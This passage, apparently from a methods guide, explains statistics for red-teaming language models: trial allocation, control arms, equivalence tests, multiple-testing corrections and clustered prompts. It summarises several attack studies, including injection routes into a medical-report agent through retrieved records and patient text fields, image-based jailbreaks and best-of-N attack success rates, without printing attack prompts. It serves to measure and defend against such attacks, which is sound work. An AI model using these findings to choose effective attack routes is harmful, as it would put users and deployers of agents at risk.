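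More controls are also worthwhile when control trials cost less than attack trials. If an attack trial costs c₁ and a control trial costs c₀, the best ratio of attack to control trials is (σ₁/σ₀) × √(c₀/c₁). With success rates of 40% in the attack arm and 10% in the control arm, this ratio is 1.6 when the costs are equal. It falls to 0.8 when an attack trial costs four times as much, so the control arm should then be the larger one.

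The best division of trials also depends on the choice of measure. For the logarithm of the rate ratio, each arm contributes (1 − p)/(np) to the variance, which is larger for lower rates. At the same two rates, the best division of 40 trials for estimating the ratio is about 12 attacks and 28 controls. This would cut the variance of the log ratio by more than half compared with 30 attacks and 10 controls. Researchers who plan to report how many times an attack multiplies the success rate should therefore run most of their trials without the attack.

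For most studies of this size, a sensible split between the attack and control arms is somewhere from 20/20 to 25/15. A 30/10 split makes sense when the main aim is to estimate the attack success rate and the control arm is only needed to detect a badly designed test, such as one whose prompts succeed without any attack.

### One control arm for several attacks

Researchers who test several attacks on one model can compare them all with the same control arm. Suppose they have 120 trials in total for four attacks, and all arms have the same variance, σ². Four separate studies would have 15 attack trials and 15 controls each, and the variance of each difference between attack and control would be σ² × (1/15 + 1/15) = 0.133σ². If the attacks share a control arm and all five arms have 24 trials, the variance falls to 0.083σ².

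A larger control arm reduces the variance a little further, because every comparison uses it. To minimise the sum of the variances of k comparisons, the control arm should be √k times as large as each attack arm. With four attacks and 120 trials in total, this means 40 controls and 20 trials of each attack, which gives each comparison a variance of 0.075σ². *Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial*, a review of medical trial methods, traces the square-root rule to the statistician Charles Dunnett.

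The square-root rule assumes equal variances. When they differ, Yamin gives the ratio of the control arm to an attack arm as √k × σ₀/σ, where σ is the standard deviation in that attack arm. If all four attacks succeed 40% of the time and the control 10%, the ratio is only 1.22, so 120 trials would be split into 28 controls and 23 trials of each attack. Researchers who don't know the rates in advance can use the square-root rule as a cautious default, since it protects them if the control rate turns out to be high.

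Because the four attacks share a control arm, chance error in that arm also affects all four comparisons. If the control arm happens to have too few successes, all four attacks look more effective than they are. Four significant results against one control arm are therefore weaker evidence than four significant results with separate controls.

Sharing a control arm also requires testing every attack with the same kind of requests, model settings, judge and number of attempts as the control arm. When the control data were collected matters too. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* (Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues, 2024) studies medical trials that add new treatments while running. Including control patients who enrolled before a treatment was added can make the estimate of its effect more precise, but can also bias it if outcomes change over time.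 A regression model that includes the time period can remove this bias if the change affects all arms equally on the scale the model uses.

Similar changes can happen in red teaming when a provider updates a hosted model or its filters. If researchers run controls in March and add a new attack in May, the comparison mixes the effect of the attack with the effect of any update. They can avoid this by running some new controls alongside each new attack, in random order.

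Bofill Roig and colleagues also found that the square-root rule is generally not optimal when treatments join at different times. If a second treatment joins after the trial has used at least half of its total sample, the best design is two separate trials. This result assumes that the analysis compares each treatment only with controls from the same period, and that the aim is to make the less precise of the two estimates as precise as possible.

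### Borrowed controls

Researchers might add results from an earlier study instead of running more controls. Suppose that study sent 40 similar requests to the same model without an attack and saw 4 successes. Pooling them with the new controls gives 5 successes in 50, and the p-value from Fisher's exact test against the attack's 12 in 30 falls from 0.124 to 0.004.

Medical statisticians have debated the use of historical controls since Stuart Pocock popularised it in the 1970s. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* explains that earlier controls can add power and precision when they are consistent with the current ones, but otherwise can bias the estimated effect, produce more false positives and reduce power.

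The bias can be severe. Suppose the attack is useless and the current model complies 25% of the time with or without it, but the model in the earlier study complied only 10% of the time. The pooled control rate would average (2.5 + 4)/50 = 13%, so the attack would appear to add 12 percentage points. By a normal approximation, Pearson's test would find a significant difference in about 29% of studies instead of 5%. More old controls would make the problem worse, because they would pull the pooled rate closer to 10% and narrow the interval around it.

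There are too few current controls to check whether the old ones match them. The observed success rate is 10% in both arms, with 1 success in 10 in the new arm and 4 in 40 in the old one. But Newcombe's interval for the difference is −15 to 31 points, so the current model could comply with ordinary requests far more often than the earlier one did.

Researchers therefore have to use the design of the two studies to justify borrowing old control data. *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* describes a method for testing whether old and new controls are equivalent before pooling them. It also recommends deciding which variables are needed and which cases qualify before searching for old data. For a language model, the corresponding conditions would be the same model version and settings, requests from the same source, the same judge and the same number of attempts.

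Borrowing control data from other models requires the stronger assumption that the models comply with the requests equally often. That assumption can be badly wrong. In the control results that Chouldechova and colleagues discussed, the same prompts succeeded far more often on Vicuna than on Llama 2.

A published baseline also has sampling error. If a developer reports a 2% baseline from 1 success in 50, the Wilson interval is 0.4% to 10.5%, and a test that treats the baseline as exactly 2% ignores that uncertainty. *Reference curve sampling variability in one–sample log–rank tests* finds that treating the baseline as exact in studies of patient survival drastically affects the false-positive rate.

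Many red-teaming studies can avoid these problems by running more control trials. A control trial often takes less work than an attack trial because it needs no attack, and the researchers already have the requests. Resending the 30 requests from the attack arm without the attack would give them 30 current controls and a paired comparison.

### "No difference found" and "no difference"

A small control arm makes it easy to miss a real effect, and researchers may then report that there was none. Halsey's guide for biologists, *Saying 'no' with confidence* (2025), points out that an ordinary p-value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it. Mistaking a non-significant result for evidence of no effect is common. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined 278 claims about non-significant results in paper abstracts and classified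 63% as claiming evidence of no effect.

Suppose the developer updates the model from the invented study, and a new test finds 3 successes in 30 attack trials and 1 in 10 controls. Both rates are 10% and Fisher's p-value is 1. This result doesn't show that the attack has stopped working. Newcombe's 95% interval for the difference is −31 to 18 points, so the attack could still be adding 15 points to the success rate.

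To support a claim of no difference, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then run one-sided tests of two hypotheses, that the attack raises the success rate by at least the margin and that it lowers the rate by at least the margin. If they reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the true difference is inside the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.

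For the updated model, the 90% interval for the difference in success rates is −25 to 15 percentage points. This extends beyond the 10-point margin, so the study fails to show equivalence. If each arm had 6 successes in 60 trials, the interval would be −9.5 to 9.5 points and the study would show equivalence.

If the developer cares only about whether the attack raises the success rate, researchers need only the test at the upper end. Medical non-inferiority trials do the same when they try to show that a treatment is not worse than another by more than a margin. The updated model still fails this test, because its upper limit of 14.7 points exceeds 10. The main obstacle is the attack arm, where 3 successes in 30 leave open a much higher attack rate. Even if the control rate were known to be exactly 10%, the upper limit would fall only to 12.6 points. A small control arm is therefore a bigger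 problem for researchers who want to show that an attack works than for those who want to show that it adds little.

Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the data, because afterwards they can always find one that the interval fits. They also have to justify it by its consequences. A margin of ten percentage points might be acceptable for rude replies but far too large for unauthorised payments by an agent.

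Each session also included a request for a short computer program, which ChatGPT granted in all 40 sessions. DeVilling takes this as confirmation that the effect is specific to images. With no refusals in the 30 triggered sessions, the exact one-sided upper bound on the refusal rate is 9.5%, so the trigger can't have raised the rate by more than that. This rules out a ten-point increase but not a five-point one. The result supports the claim that the trigger affects image requests much more than this text request, but it doesn't show that text requests are unaffected.

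DeVilling also found no significant change in refusals over time (p = 0.91) and suggests that a refusal sets a flag that stays fixed for the session, rather than having an effect that fades. ChatGPT refused 39 of 40 image requests in the first two minutes after the trigger and 27 of 28 after more than five minutes. Even if all these requests were independent, Newcombe's 95% interval for the difference would include a drop of up to 15 percentage points in the refusal rate, so a slow decline remains possible.

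## How should the analysis change when several models are tested?

Researchers often run one attack on several models and compare each model with its own control arm. Every comparison is another chance of a false positive. Suppose the attack is useless but each test has a 5% chance of finding an effect anyway. If the m tests are independent, they all avoid this error with probability 0.95^m, so the probability of at least one false positive is

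1 − 0.95^m.

If each model gets one independent test at the 5% significance level and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five models and 64% for twenty. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate, and they call the set of tests it covers a family.

Conservative tests produce fewer false positives. With arms of 30 and 10 trials, Fisher's exact test can have a false-positive rate of 2.8% rather than 5%. Five independent tests at that rate would still produce at least one false positive about 13% of the time, well above 5%.

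### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of m hypotheses at the overall error level divided by m. With five models and an overall level of 0.05, a p-value must be 0.01 or less to count as significant. The correction is named after Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, although *Etymologia* (2015), a note on the term's history, credits the method to Olive Jean Dunn.

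Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, give a short proof that it works. Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. A test rejects a true null hypothesis at the 0.05/m level with probability at most 0.05/m, so

P(at least one false positive) ≤ m₀ × 0.05/m ≤ 0.05.

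The proof does not require the tests to be independent. This matters because researchers usually send the same requests to every model, so an unlucky split of those requests between the arms can skew the results of several tests at once.

Dependence between the tests affects how conservative the correction is. Five independent tests at the 0.01 level have a family-wise error rate of 4.9%, so the correction is barely stricter than necessary. If the five models always gave identical responses, the tests would all err together and the rate would be at most 1%, which is stricter than necessary.

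Bender and Lange (2001), in *Adjusting for multiple testing*, recommend resampling for highly correlated tests because it has considerably more power. If every model received the same requests in the same arms, researchers can keep each request's results from all models together and randomly reassign the requests to arms thousands of times. Each time, they record the smallest p-value from any model. A model's adjusted p-value is the share of reassignments in which this smallest p-value is no larger than that model's original p-value.

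### Holm's method

Sture Holm published a less strict method in 1979. Researchers sort the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that misses its threshold. Suppose tests on five models give the p-values in the first column:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
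| 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.016 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.030 | 0.01 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| 0.200 | 0.01 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni rejects one null hypothesis and Holm rejects three.

The looser thresholds still keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. When Holm's method reaches the true null hypothesis with the smallest p-value, all m₀ true null hypotheses are still untested, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true null hypotheses to have a p-value of 0.05/m₀ or less. The chance of that is at most m₀ × 0.05/m₀, or 0.05.

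This proof doesn't need independence either. Holm's method rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for tests. It remains useful for confidence intervals. If researchers give each of five models a 99% interval, all five intervals will contain their true rates in at least 95% of studies, provided each interval has its stated coverage.

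### False discovery rates

The last column of the table is for the method that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the rejected hypotheses. The share counts as zero when there are no rejections. Researchers find the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, then reject the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. In the example, they reject four hypotheses.

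If an attack works on none of the models, every rejection is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The two differ when some effects are real. A team that screens 200 attacks and finds 40 that seem to work may accept about two false leads, since it will test all 40 again. The false discovery rate is less suitable for a report that names four vulnerable models, because each developer wants to know about its own model, and an error rate averaged over the list does not limit the chance of error for any particular model.

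The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or to have a certain kind of positive dependence. *A discrete modification of the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure* (2016) builds on a version whose guarantee holds under any dependence. That version divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.28 for five tests, and would reject only one hypothesis in the example. For a few named models, Holm's method is the better choice.

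### Corrections in small samples

Any correction for multiple tests substantially reduces power when the arms are small. If none of ten control trials succeeds, the attack needs 10 successes in 30 trials to reach the 0.05 level on Fisher's test and 14 to reach 0.01. For an attack with a true success rate of 40%, the chance of getting enough successes falls from 82% to 29%.

With very small arms, correcting for several models can make significance impossible. Suppose each model gets five attack trials and five control trials. The most extreme result, five successes against none, has a two-sided p-value of 2/C(10, 5) = 0.0079. With ten models the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005, so no model's result can be significant even if the attack always works and the controls never do. Holm's method doesn't help, because its first threshold is the same. One more trial in each arm would lower the smallest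 possible p-value to 0.0022.

Paired designs have a similar limit. *High-dimensional randomization-based inference capitalizing on classical design and modern computing* describes it for medical trials in which each participant receives both treatments in random order. With N participants, the p-value can't be less than 1/2^N. McNemar's exact test needs at least six discordant pairs to reach the 0.05 level, eight to reach 0.01 and nine to reach 0.005.

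Robert Tarone's 1990 remedy is to correct only for tests that could reach the threshold, because the others cannot produce a false positive. For Fisher's test, the total number of successes in the two arms determines the smallest possible p-value. Tarone's method finds the smallest whole number K such that at most K tests could reach a p-value of 0.05/K. Researchers then run only those tests, at the 0.05/K level. By the same sum as before, the family-wise error rate is at most K × 0.05/K = 0.05.

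Suppose that three of the ten models have five successes in their ten trials, counting both arms, and the other seven have three or fewer. With three successes the smallest possible p-value is 0.17, so those seven models are excluded. The remaining three could each reach 0.0079, so K is 3 and the threshold is 0.0167. A model with five attack successes and no control successes is now significant. Excluding models this way isn't choosing tests by their results, because the total number of successes doesn't show which arm they came from.

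Under Tarone's method, a result can be significant at a strict overall level but not at a looser one. Suppose one test has a p-value of 0.045 and a smallest possible p-value of 0.02, while another test's p-value can't go below 0.055. At an overall level of 5%, only the first test counts, and it is significant. At 6%, both count, the threshold drops to 0.03, and the first test is no longer significant. In *Improvements and Modifications of Tarone's Multiple Test Procedure for Discrete Data*, Krummenauer and Hommel set out to repair this flaw. Zhu and Guo (2017) developed versions of the Bonferroni and Holm methods that use the probabilities of all the possible p-values instead of only the smallest one. These versions are more powerful than Tarone-type methods and control the family-wise error rate under any dependence.

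*Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (Maiorano, 2026) shows how much these details can matter. It tested a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in five threat categories, which raises the same problem as testing five models. The study switched off a filter that blocks prompts matching fixed text patterns, to see how often the model itself refused. A simple check for refusal phrases found no refusals, and every p-value was 1.00. A second comparison used rewritten prompts and a language model as judge. The share of refusals rose from 0% to between 56% and 100%, depending on the category, with all five p-values below 0.01.

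Maiorano made two comparisons in each of five categories, for a total of ten tests, and did not correct for multiple testing. The Bonferroni threshold for ten tests is 0.005. Maiorano argues that a correction would not change the qualitative conclusion because every p-value was either 1.00 or below 0.01.

But a p-value below 0.01 can still be above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005. In the smallest category, the published intervals imply 0 refusals in 5 trials against 5 in 5, which gives p = 0.0079. This fails the Bonferroni test but passes Holm's, because the other four effects have much smaller p-values and the threshold for the fifth-smallest is 0.05/6 = 0.0083. The paper's reasoning is therefore wrong for this category, although Holm's correction, which is better, supports its conclusion.

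The paper also reports seven more p-values, all 1.00, for other comparisons. If the family included all 17 tests, Holm's fifth threshold would be 0.0038 and the result for the smallest category would not be significant. Tarone's method gives a threshold of 0.01 with or without these seven tests, because 12 of the 17 tests had no refusals in either group and so could not have been significant. The number of trials also suggests that all five in the smallest category came from a single original prompt, a weakness that none of these corrections addresses.

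### Which tests belong to a family?

Bender and Lange advise controlling the family-wise error rate when researchers will combine the results of several tests into one conclusion. In their example, a trial compares three new treatments with a standard one. All six pairwise comparisons could form one family, but if the main aim is to compare the new treatments with the standard one, those three comparisons can form their own family, and the three among the new treatments can form a secondary one. For a study of one attack on several models, the natural main family is the set of attack-against-control tests, one for each model.

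Whether researchers need a correction also depends on the claim they intend to make. They need one if they will claim that the attack works when any of five models gives a significant result, but not if they will make a claim only when all five do. To claim wrongly that the attack works on all five, they would have to reject at least one true null hypothesis, and the chance of rejecting that particular one is at most 5%. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, makes this point about medical treatments that must succeed on every outcome. Bender and Lange say that a correction is needed to claim that all three treatments differ from the standard one, but Frane's argument is right here.

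Researchers can also avoid a correction by naming one main test in advance. Pawitan and Sjölander discuss a cancer drug trial with ten outcomes. The smallest p-value, for a measure of how well patients function, was 0.007, and the Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.07. If the researchers had named that measure as their main interest beforehand, the p-value would not have needed correction.

Pawitan and Sjölander then imagine that the researchers share only that measure with a second group, which studies nothing else. The second group has run one test and can claim significance from the same data. The same thing could happen in red teaming if a team tested ten models and sent each developer only its own result. Pawitan and Sjölander attribute the puzzle to the p-value's two uses. It does not depend on other tests when it measures the evidence in one dataset, but it does depend on what else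 the researchers would have reported when it is part of a rule with a known error rate.

No correction for multiple testing can fix a family of tests that researchers chose after seeing the results. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) attacked two designs of a software agent that writes medical reports, an insecure original and a more secure redesign, and grouped the attacks by four goals after the results were in. The p-values for the redesign's effect were 0.002 for attacks that replaced the report, 0.003 for those that altered the diagnosis, 0.016 for those that misused the agent's tools and 0.070 for those that disclosed data. The first two would be significant after a Bonferroni correction, and the first three after a Holm correction. But someone who has seen the results can group the attacks in ways that happen to produce small p-values, so Kearns rightly presents the table of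 these results as exploratory.

### The case against correction

Some researchers reject routine correction. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that correction assumes chance explains everything, whereas scientists look for regularities in nature. Correction also makes researchers miss real effects, and he thought they should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong. He called adjustment an "insurance policy" and pointed out that each true null hypothesis has the same 5% chance of rejection whether a researcher tests one or a billion.

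Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, added that a correction protects only against wrongly rejecting the claim that no effect exists anywhere, which researchers rarely care about. He also found it absurd that the meaning of one comparison should depend on how many others someone made. For example, a patient's abnormal blood count does not become normal because the doctor ordered a second test. There is also no clear limit on which tests to correct for, since they might include unpublished tests, future papers or everything a researcher does in a lifetime.

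Frane replies that Perneger misdescribes the method. As the proof above shows, Bonferroni limits false positives whichever null hypotheses are true, so researchers can say which effects are significant, not merely that at least one is. Even two true null hypotheses nearly double the error rate, so the problem can arise when other null hypotheses are false. Frane accepts that choosing a family takes judgement, but so does choosing a sample size or a significance level. His remedy for missed effects is a larger sample.

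Perneger's case against correction is weaker when several models are tested, because he accepts correction when researchers repeat the same test in many subsamples with no prior reason to expect differences between them. Running one attack on many models closely resembles this. Even then, he would prefer that researchers simply describe what they did and why.

Rothman's point about individual tests is correct, and it matters to a developer who always planned to look at one model, but it does not help a reader who hears only about the models that reached significance. The relative harm of false positives and false negatives also depends on how the results will be used. Pawitan and Sjölander note that early studies of candidate genes produced few findings that other researchers could replicate, and that geneticists then accepted a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. A developer looking for weaknesses may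 prefer a looser threshold, since a false alarm leads to another round of testing while a missed attack leaves the model vulnerable. For public claims about named models, researchers can print the unadjusted p-values beside Holm's adjusted ones, so that readers interested in one model and readers who see only the significant results both have the number they need.

### Significant on one model but not on another

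Suppose an attack succeeds in 12 of 30 trials on model A and 9 of 30 on model B, and each model's control arm has 3 successes in 30. Fisher's p-value is 0.015 for A and 0.10 for B. These p-values don't establish that A is vulnerable and B is not, or even that A is more vulnerable than B. The difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may not itself be significant, as Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern warned in 2006.

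To compare the models, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects. The attack adds 30 percentage points on A and 20 on B, with standard errors of 10.5 and 10.0 points. If the results are independent, the difference between the effects has a standard error of √(10.5² + 10.0²) = 14.5 points. The estimated effect is 10 points larger on A, but the approximate 95% interval of −18 to 38 points is too wide to show which model the attack affects more.

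Statisticians call this a test of interaction. Bender and Lange recommend it for comparing subgroups of patients but warn that it generally has low power. Comparing every pair of models also quickly enlarges the family of tests, since ten models make 45 pairs.

*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) used the same 313 harmful requests to test five models that accept images. Removing one feature of the attack images lowered the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by 12 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 17), with a Holm-adjusted p-value below 0.001. On the other four models, the adjusted p-values were 0.07 or more. The smallest effects the study could reliably detect were about 6 to 10 points, so it could easily have missed smaller effects on those models. The tests support the paper's claim, which is limited to Qwen3-VL-8B, but they don't show that the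 feature matters more on that model than on the others.

### The worst of several models

Researchers who test many models tend to highlight the one with the highest attack success rate. That observed rate usually overestimates the model's true rate, because a model can rank highest partly by chance. Suppose ten models all have a true rate of 40% and each faces 30 independent attack trials. The highest observed rate will average 54% and the lowest 27%, so a reader could see a twofold gap in safety where none exists. With five models, the highest will average 50%.

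An ordinary interval around the top rate does not account for this selection. For 16 successes in 30, the 95% Wilson interval is 36% to 70%. A Bonferroni interval for ten models uses the 99.5% level and runs from 30% to 75%. It allows for the selection but is still centred near the inflated rate. If the exact rate matters, the best solution is to rerun the top model on new prompts and report the new result separately, because selection does not bias that result upward.

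### Pooling the models

Separate tests can miss an effect that is clear from all the models together. Suppose five models each produce the invented study's result of 12 successes in 30 attack trials and 1 in 10 controls. Fisher's p-value is 0.124 for each model, so none of the results is significant even without a correction. But if the attack had no effect, five independent studies would be unlikely to all show a difference this large in the same direction.

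The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test combines them. For each model, it compares the number of attack successes, a, with the number to expect if both arms had the same rate, E, and computes the variance V of that number with the table's margins fixed. It then adds across models before squaring:

χ² = (Σ(a − E))² / ΣV.

Here, for every model, a − E is 12 − 9.75 = 2.25 and V is 1.6875. One model gives χ² = 3.00, the same as the N−1 chi-square test. Five models together give χ² = 11.25²/8.4375 = 15.0, with a p-value of 0.0001.

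This test is stratified, meaning it compares attack with control only within each model. Pooling the counts across models can show an effect even when the attack does nothing. Suppose model A complies half the time and model B a tenth of the time, with or without the attack. If A gets 40 attack trials and 10 controls, while B gets 10 and 40, the pooled rates will be about 42% with the attack and 18% without it, only because most of the attack trials went to model A.

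A significant pooled result shows that the attack works on at least one model, but not which one. The test also loses power if the attack raises the success rate on some models and lowers it on others, because the differences cancel.

The calculation also assumes that the models' results are independent, and they may not be if every model faced the same requests. In the extreme case of five models that always respond alike, the five tables would be one study copied five times. Kearns had to deal with this problem. The study replayed the same 20 attack scenarios for each of two routes into the medical agent, once per model and design. One route was through the reference records the agent retrieved and the other was through text fields in patients' files. Pooled over five models, each route had 100 pairs of trials:

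| Route | Original design | Redesign | Pooled McNemar p-value | Scenarios that succeeded on fewer, more, or the same number of models | Sign test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved records | 31% | 10% | < 0.0001 | 13, 1, 6 | 0.002 |
| Text fields | 42% | 25% | 0.0009 | 10, 2, 8 | 0.039 |

McNemar's test treats the 100 pairs as independent. As a check, Kearns counted how many of the five models each scenario succeeded on under each design, and compared the counts with a sign test. This test leaves out scenarios with equal counts and measures whether the rest split between the two designs more unevenly than expected from fair coin tosses. Its sample is 20 scenarios instead of 100 pairs, so agreement between models can't inflate the sample size.

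The evidence for the text-field route becomes much weaker, with a p-value about 40 times as large. This is partly because the sign test treats a fall from five models to none the same as a fall from three to two. If we treat the two routes as a family of tests, Bonferroni's threshold of 0.025 would reject only the first null hypothesis, while Holm's method would reject both. The redesign probably helped on the text-field route too, but the p-value of 0.0009 greatly overstates the evidence if we want to generalise to new scenarios.

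Kearns also reports a rate for each model but says 20 trials per cell are too few to rank them. Against the original design, attacks through retrieved records succeeded in 10 of 20 trials on GPT-4.1-nano, 7 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6 on GPT-5.4-mini, and 4 each on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini. Reporting these five rates separately exaggerates the extremes, while giving all five models the average of 31% assumes they are equally vulnerable.

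Partial pooling moves each rate towards the average, and moves it less when the models' true rates seem to differ more. The five observed rates have a variance of 0.0155. If every model had a true rate of 31%, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.31 × 0.69/20 = 0.0107. The remaining 0.0048 is an estimate of the real variation between models. It is about three tenths of the total, so each rate keeps about three tenths of its distance from the average. GPT-4.1-nano's rate falls from 50% to 37%, and the two lowest rise from 20% to 28%.

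A full Bayesian model would estimate the average, the variation and the five rates together. It would also estimate the probability that no effects exist when a study has found some. *The dark side of the force*, a paper on comparing many medical treatments, distinguishes this from the probability of finding effects when none exist. Clinicians want the first probability, which requires a Bayesian analysis, but corrections control the second.

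This partial pooling calculation has only five models from which to estimate how much models vary, so that estimate is rough. It also treats the models' results as independent, although they faced the same scenarios, and assumes that researchers have no prior reason to expect any particular model to be worse. If GPT-4.1-nano is unusually vulnerable, the pooled estimate of 37% makes it look safer than it is. Anyone deciding whether to deploy that model should therefore also consider its own result of 10 successes in 20, which has a Wilson interval of 30% to 70%.

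## What uncertainty does the interval leave out?

The 95% Wilson interval for 12 successes in 30, 24.6% to 57.7%, allows only for chance variation among 30 independent trials. It doesn't allow for trials that tend to succeed or fail together, a choice of wording that affects every trial, or mistakes by the judge. Any of these can put the true rate outside the interval more than 5% of the time.

### Repeated runs of the same prompt

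Suppose researchers run 20 attack prompts ten times each, and 80 of the 200 runs succeed. The Wilson interval for 80 in 200 is 33.5% to 46.9%, but it treats the runs as 200 different prompts. If a prompt that succeeds once usually succeeds again, its other nine runs add little information.

Write p for the true rate, k for the number of prompts, m for the runs per prompt and ρ for the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. One run has variance p(1 − p), and two runs of the same prompt have covariance ρp(1 − p). The number of successes on one prompt therefore has variance

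m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρp(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If different prompts are independent, the observed rate over all km runs has variance

p(1 − p)/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation among trials inflates the variance of a rate. With ten runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 200 runs therefore give about as much information as 200/5.5 = 36 independent prompts, and the Wilson interval for that sample size is 25.8% to 56.1%. More runs per prompt would barely narrow the interval, because the effective sample size can never exceed k/ρ, which is 40 here.

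If each prompt has its own probability of success, the correlation ρ is the variance of those probabilities divided by p(1 − p). It is 0 if all prompts are equally likely to succeed, and 1 if each prompt either always succeeds or always fails.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how success probability varies between 159 HarmBench requests, using 10,000 attempts per request in each of 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. It modelled the requests' success probabilities with a Beta(α, β) distribution, for which the correlation between runs of the same request is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). The fitted values imply correlations from about 0.06 to 0.63, with a median of 0.23. With ten runs per request, the design effect would be between 1.5 and 6.6.

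The highest correlation was for an attack on GPT-4.1-mini with an average success rate of about 27%. According to the fitted beta distribution, 38% of requests succeed less than 1% of the time and 11% succeed more than 90% of the time. The beta distribution passed the paper's goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations, so these figures are approximate. Each attempt generated a new attack prompt for the same request. Rerunning one fixed attack prompt would give a correlation at least as high, because the runs would share the prompt as well as the request.

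### When repeated runs answer the question

Suppose the 20 prompts succeeded 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 times, which gives an estimated correlation of 0.48. A developer may only want to know how often these particular prompts work, perhaps because users have reported them. In that case only the scatter between runs of the same prompt matters. It gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points and an interval of about 35% to 45%, which is narrower than the Wilson interval for 200 independent trials. If the developer instead wants to know about other prompts of the same kind, the standard error is about 8 points.

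Repeated runs also help predict how often an attacker with many attempts would succeed. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. One simple method puts each request's observed success rate, p, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^1000. It was wrong by 12.0 percentage points on average, partly because it gives a zero chance of success to any request with no successes in 100 attempts. A prediction based on the beta distribution was wrong by 1.7 points.

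Extra runs of the same prompts soon do little to improve the estimate of the average success rate. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes ρ one third. Compared with one run per prompt, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. If researchers can write more prompts, 200 prompts run once each give a much more precise estimate than 20 prompts run ten times each.

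Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output, and Miller also warns against setting it to zero to remove the scatter between runs. Suppose the model answers each prompt with a single word, yes or no, and the probabilities of a yes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. At zero temperature the model always gives the more likely answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1 and the variance between prompts triples. If the probabilities are not symmetrical around one half, the average rate can change too.

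### Intervals for clustered trials

A cluster is a group of trials that tend to succeed or fail together, such as ten runs of one prompt or ten rewordings of one request. Social scientists use clustered standard errors for such data, and Miller introduced them to language model evaluation. Write x_c for the number of successes in cluster c, n_c for its number of trials, p̂ for the overall observed rate and n for the total number of trials. The clustered standard error is

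√(Σ(x_c − n_c × p̂)²) / n.

Across the 20 prompts, the squared differences between each prompt's successes and the expected 4 add up to 250. The clustered standard error is √250/200, or 7.9 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for 200 independent trials.

On three ordinary benchmarks, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 times as large as the usual ones. The 1.9 is for MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and it implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on versions of the same problem. In a red-teaming study that translates each request into ten languages, the usual standard errors are likely to be too small for the same reason.

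Clustered standard errors need many clusters. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered evaluations and found that with little data, neither the ordinary nor the clustered interval contained the true rate as often as it should. The reason is easiest to see in the extreme case where all runs of each prompt agree, because the clustered interval is then the Wald interval with one trial per prompt. With ten prompts, its coverage is as poor as the Wald interval's for ten trials, however many times the researchers run each prompt.

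Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. The simulation again favoured the Bayesian method, because the simulated rates came from the model's own prior. It was also a severe test, with an average correlation of about 0.6 within clusters, near the top of the range in Feng and colleagues' data.

The easiest alternative is to score each prompt by the share of its runs that succeeded and analyse the 20 scores. Their standard deviation is 0.363, so the standard error of the average is 0.363/√20, or 8.1 percentage points. Because the standard deviation is estimated from only 20 scores, the researchers multiply the standard error by 2.09, from Student's t distribution, instead of 1.96. If they also ran the same prompts without the attack, they can subtract each prompt's control score from its attack score and analyse the 20 differences in the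 same way.

A bootstrap can also resample whole prompts, keeping all ten runs of each. Resampling the 200 runs one by one would ignore the correlation.

A beta-binomial model assumes that the prompts' success probabilities follow a beta distribution and that the runs of each prompt are independent given its probability. It estimates the average and spread of these probabilities together from the success counts, and the number of runs can differ between prompts. Bowyer and colleagues use this model in their Bayesian method, and the table uses their priors.

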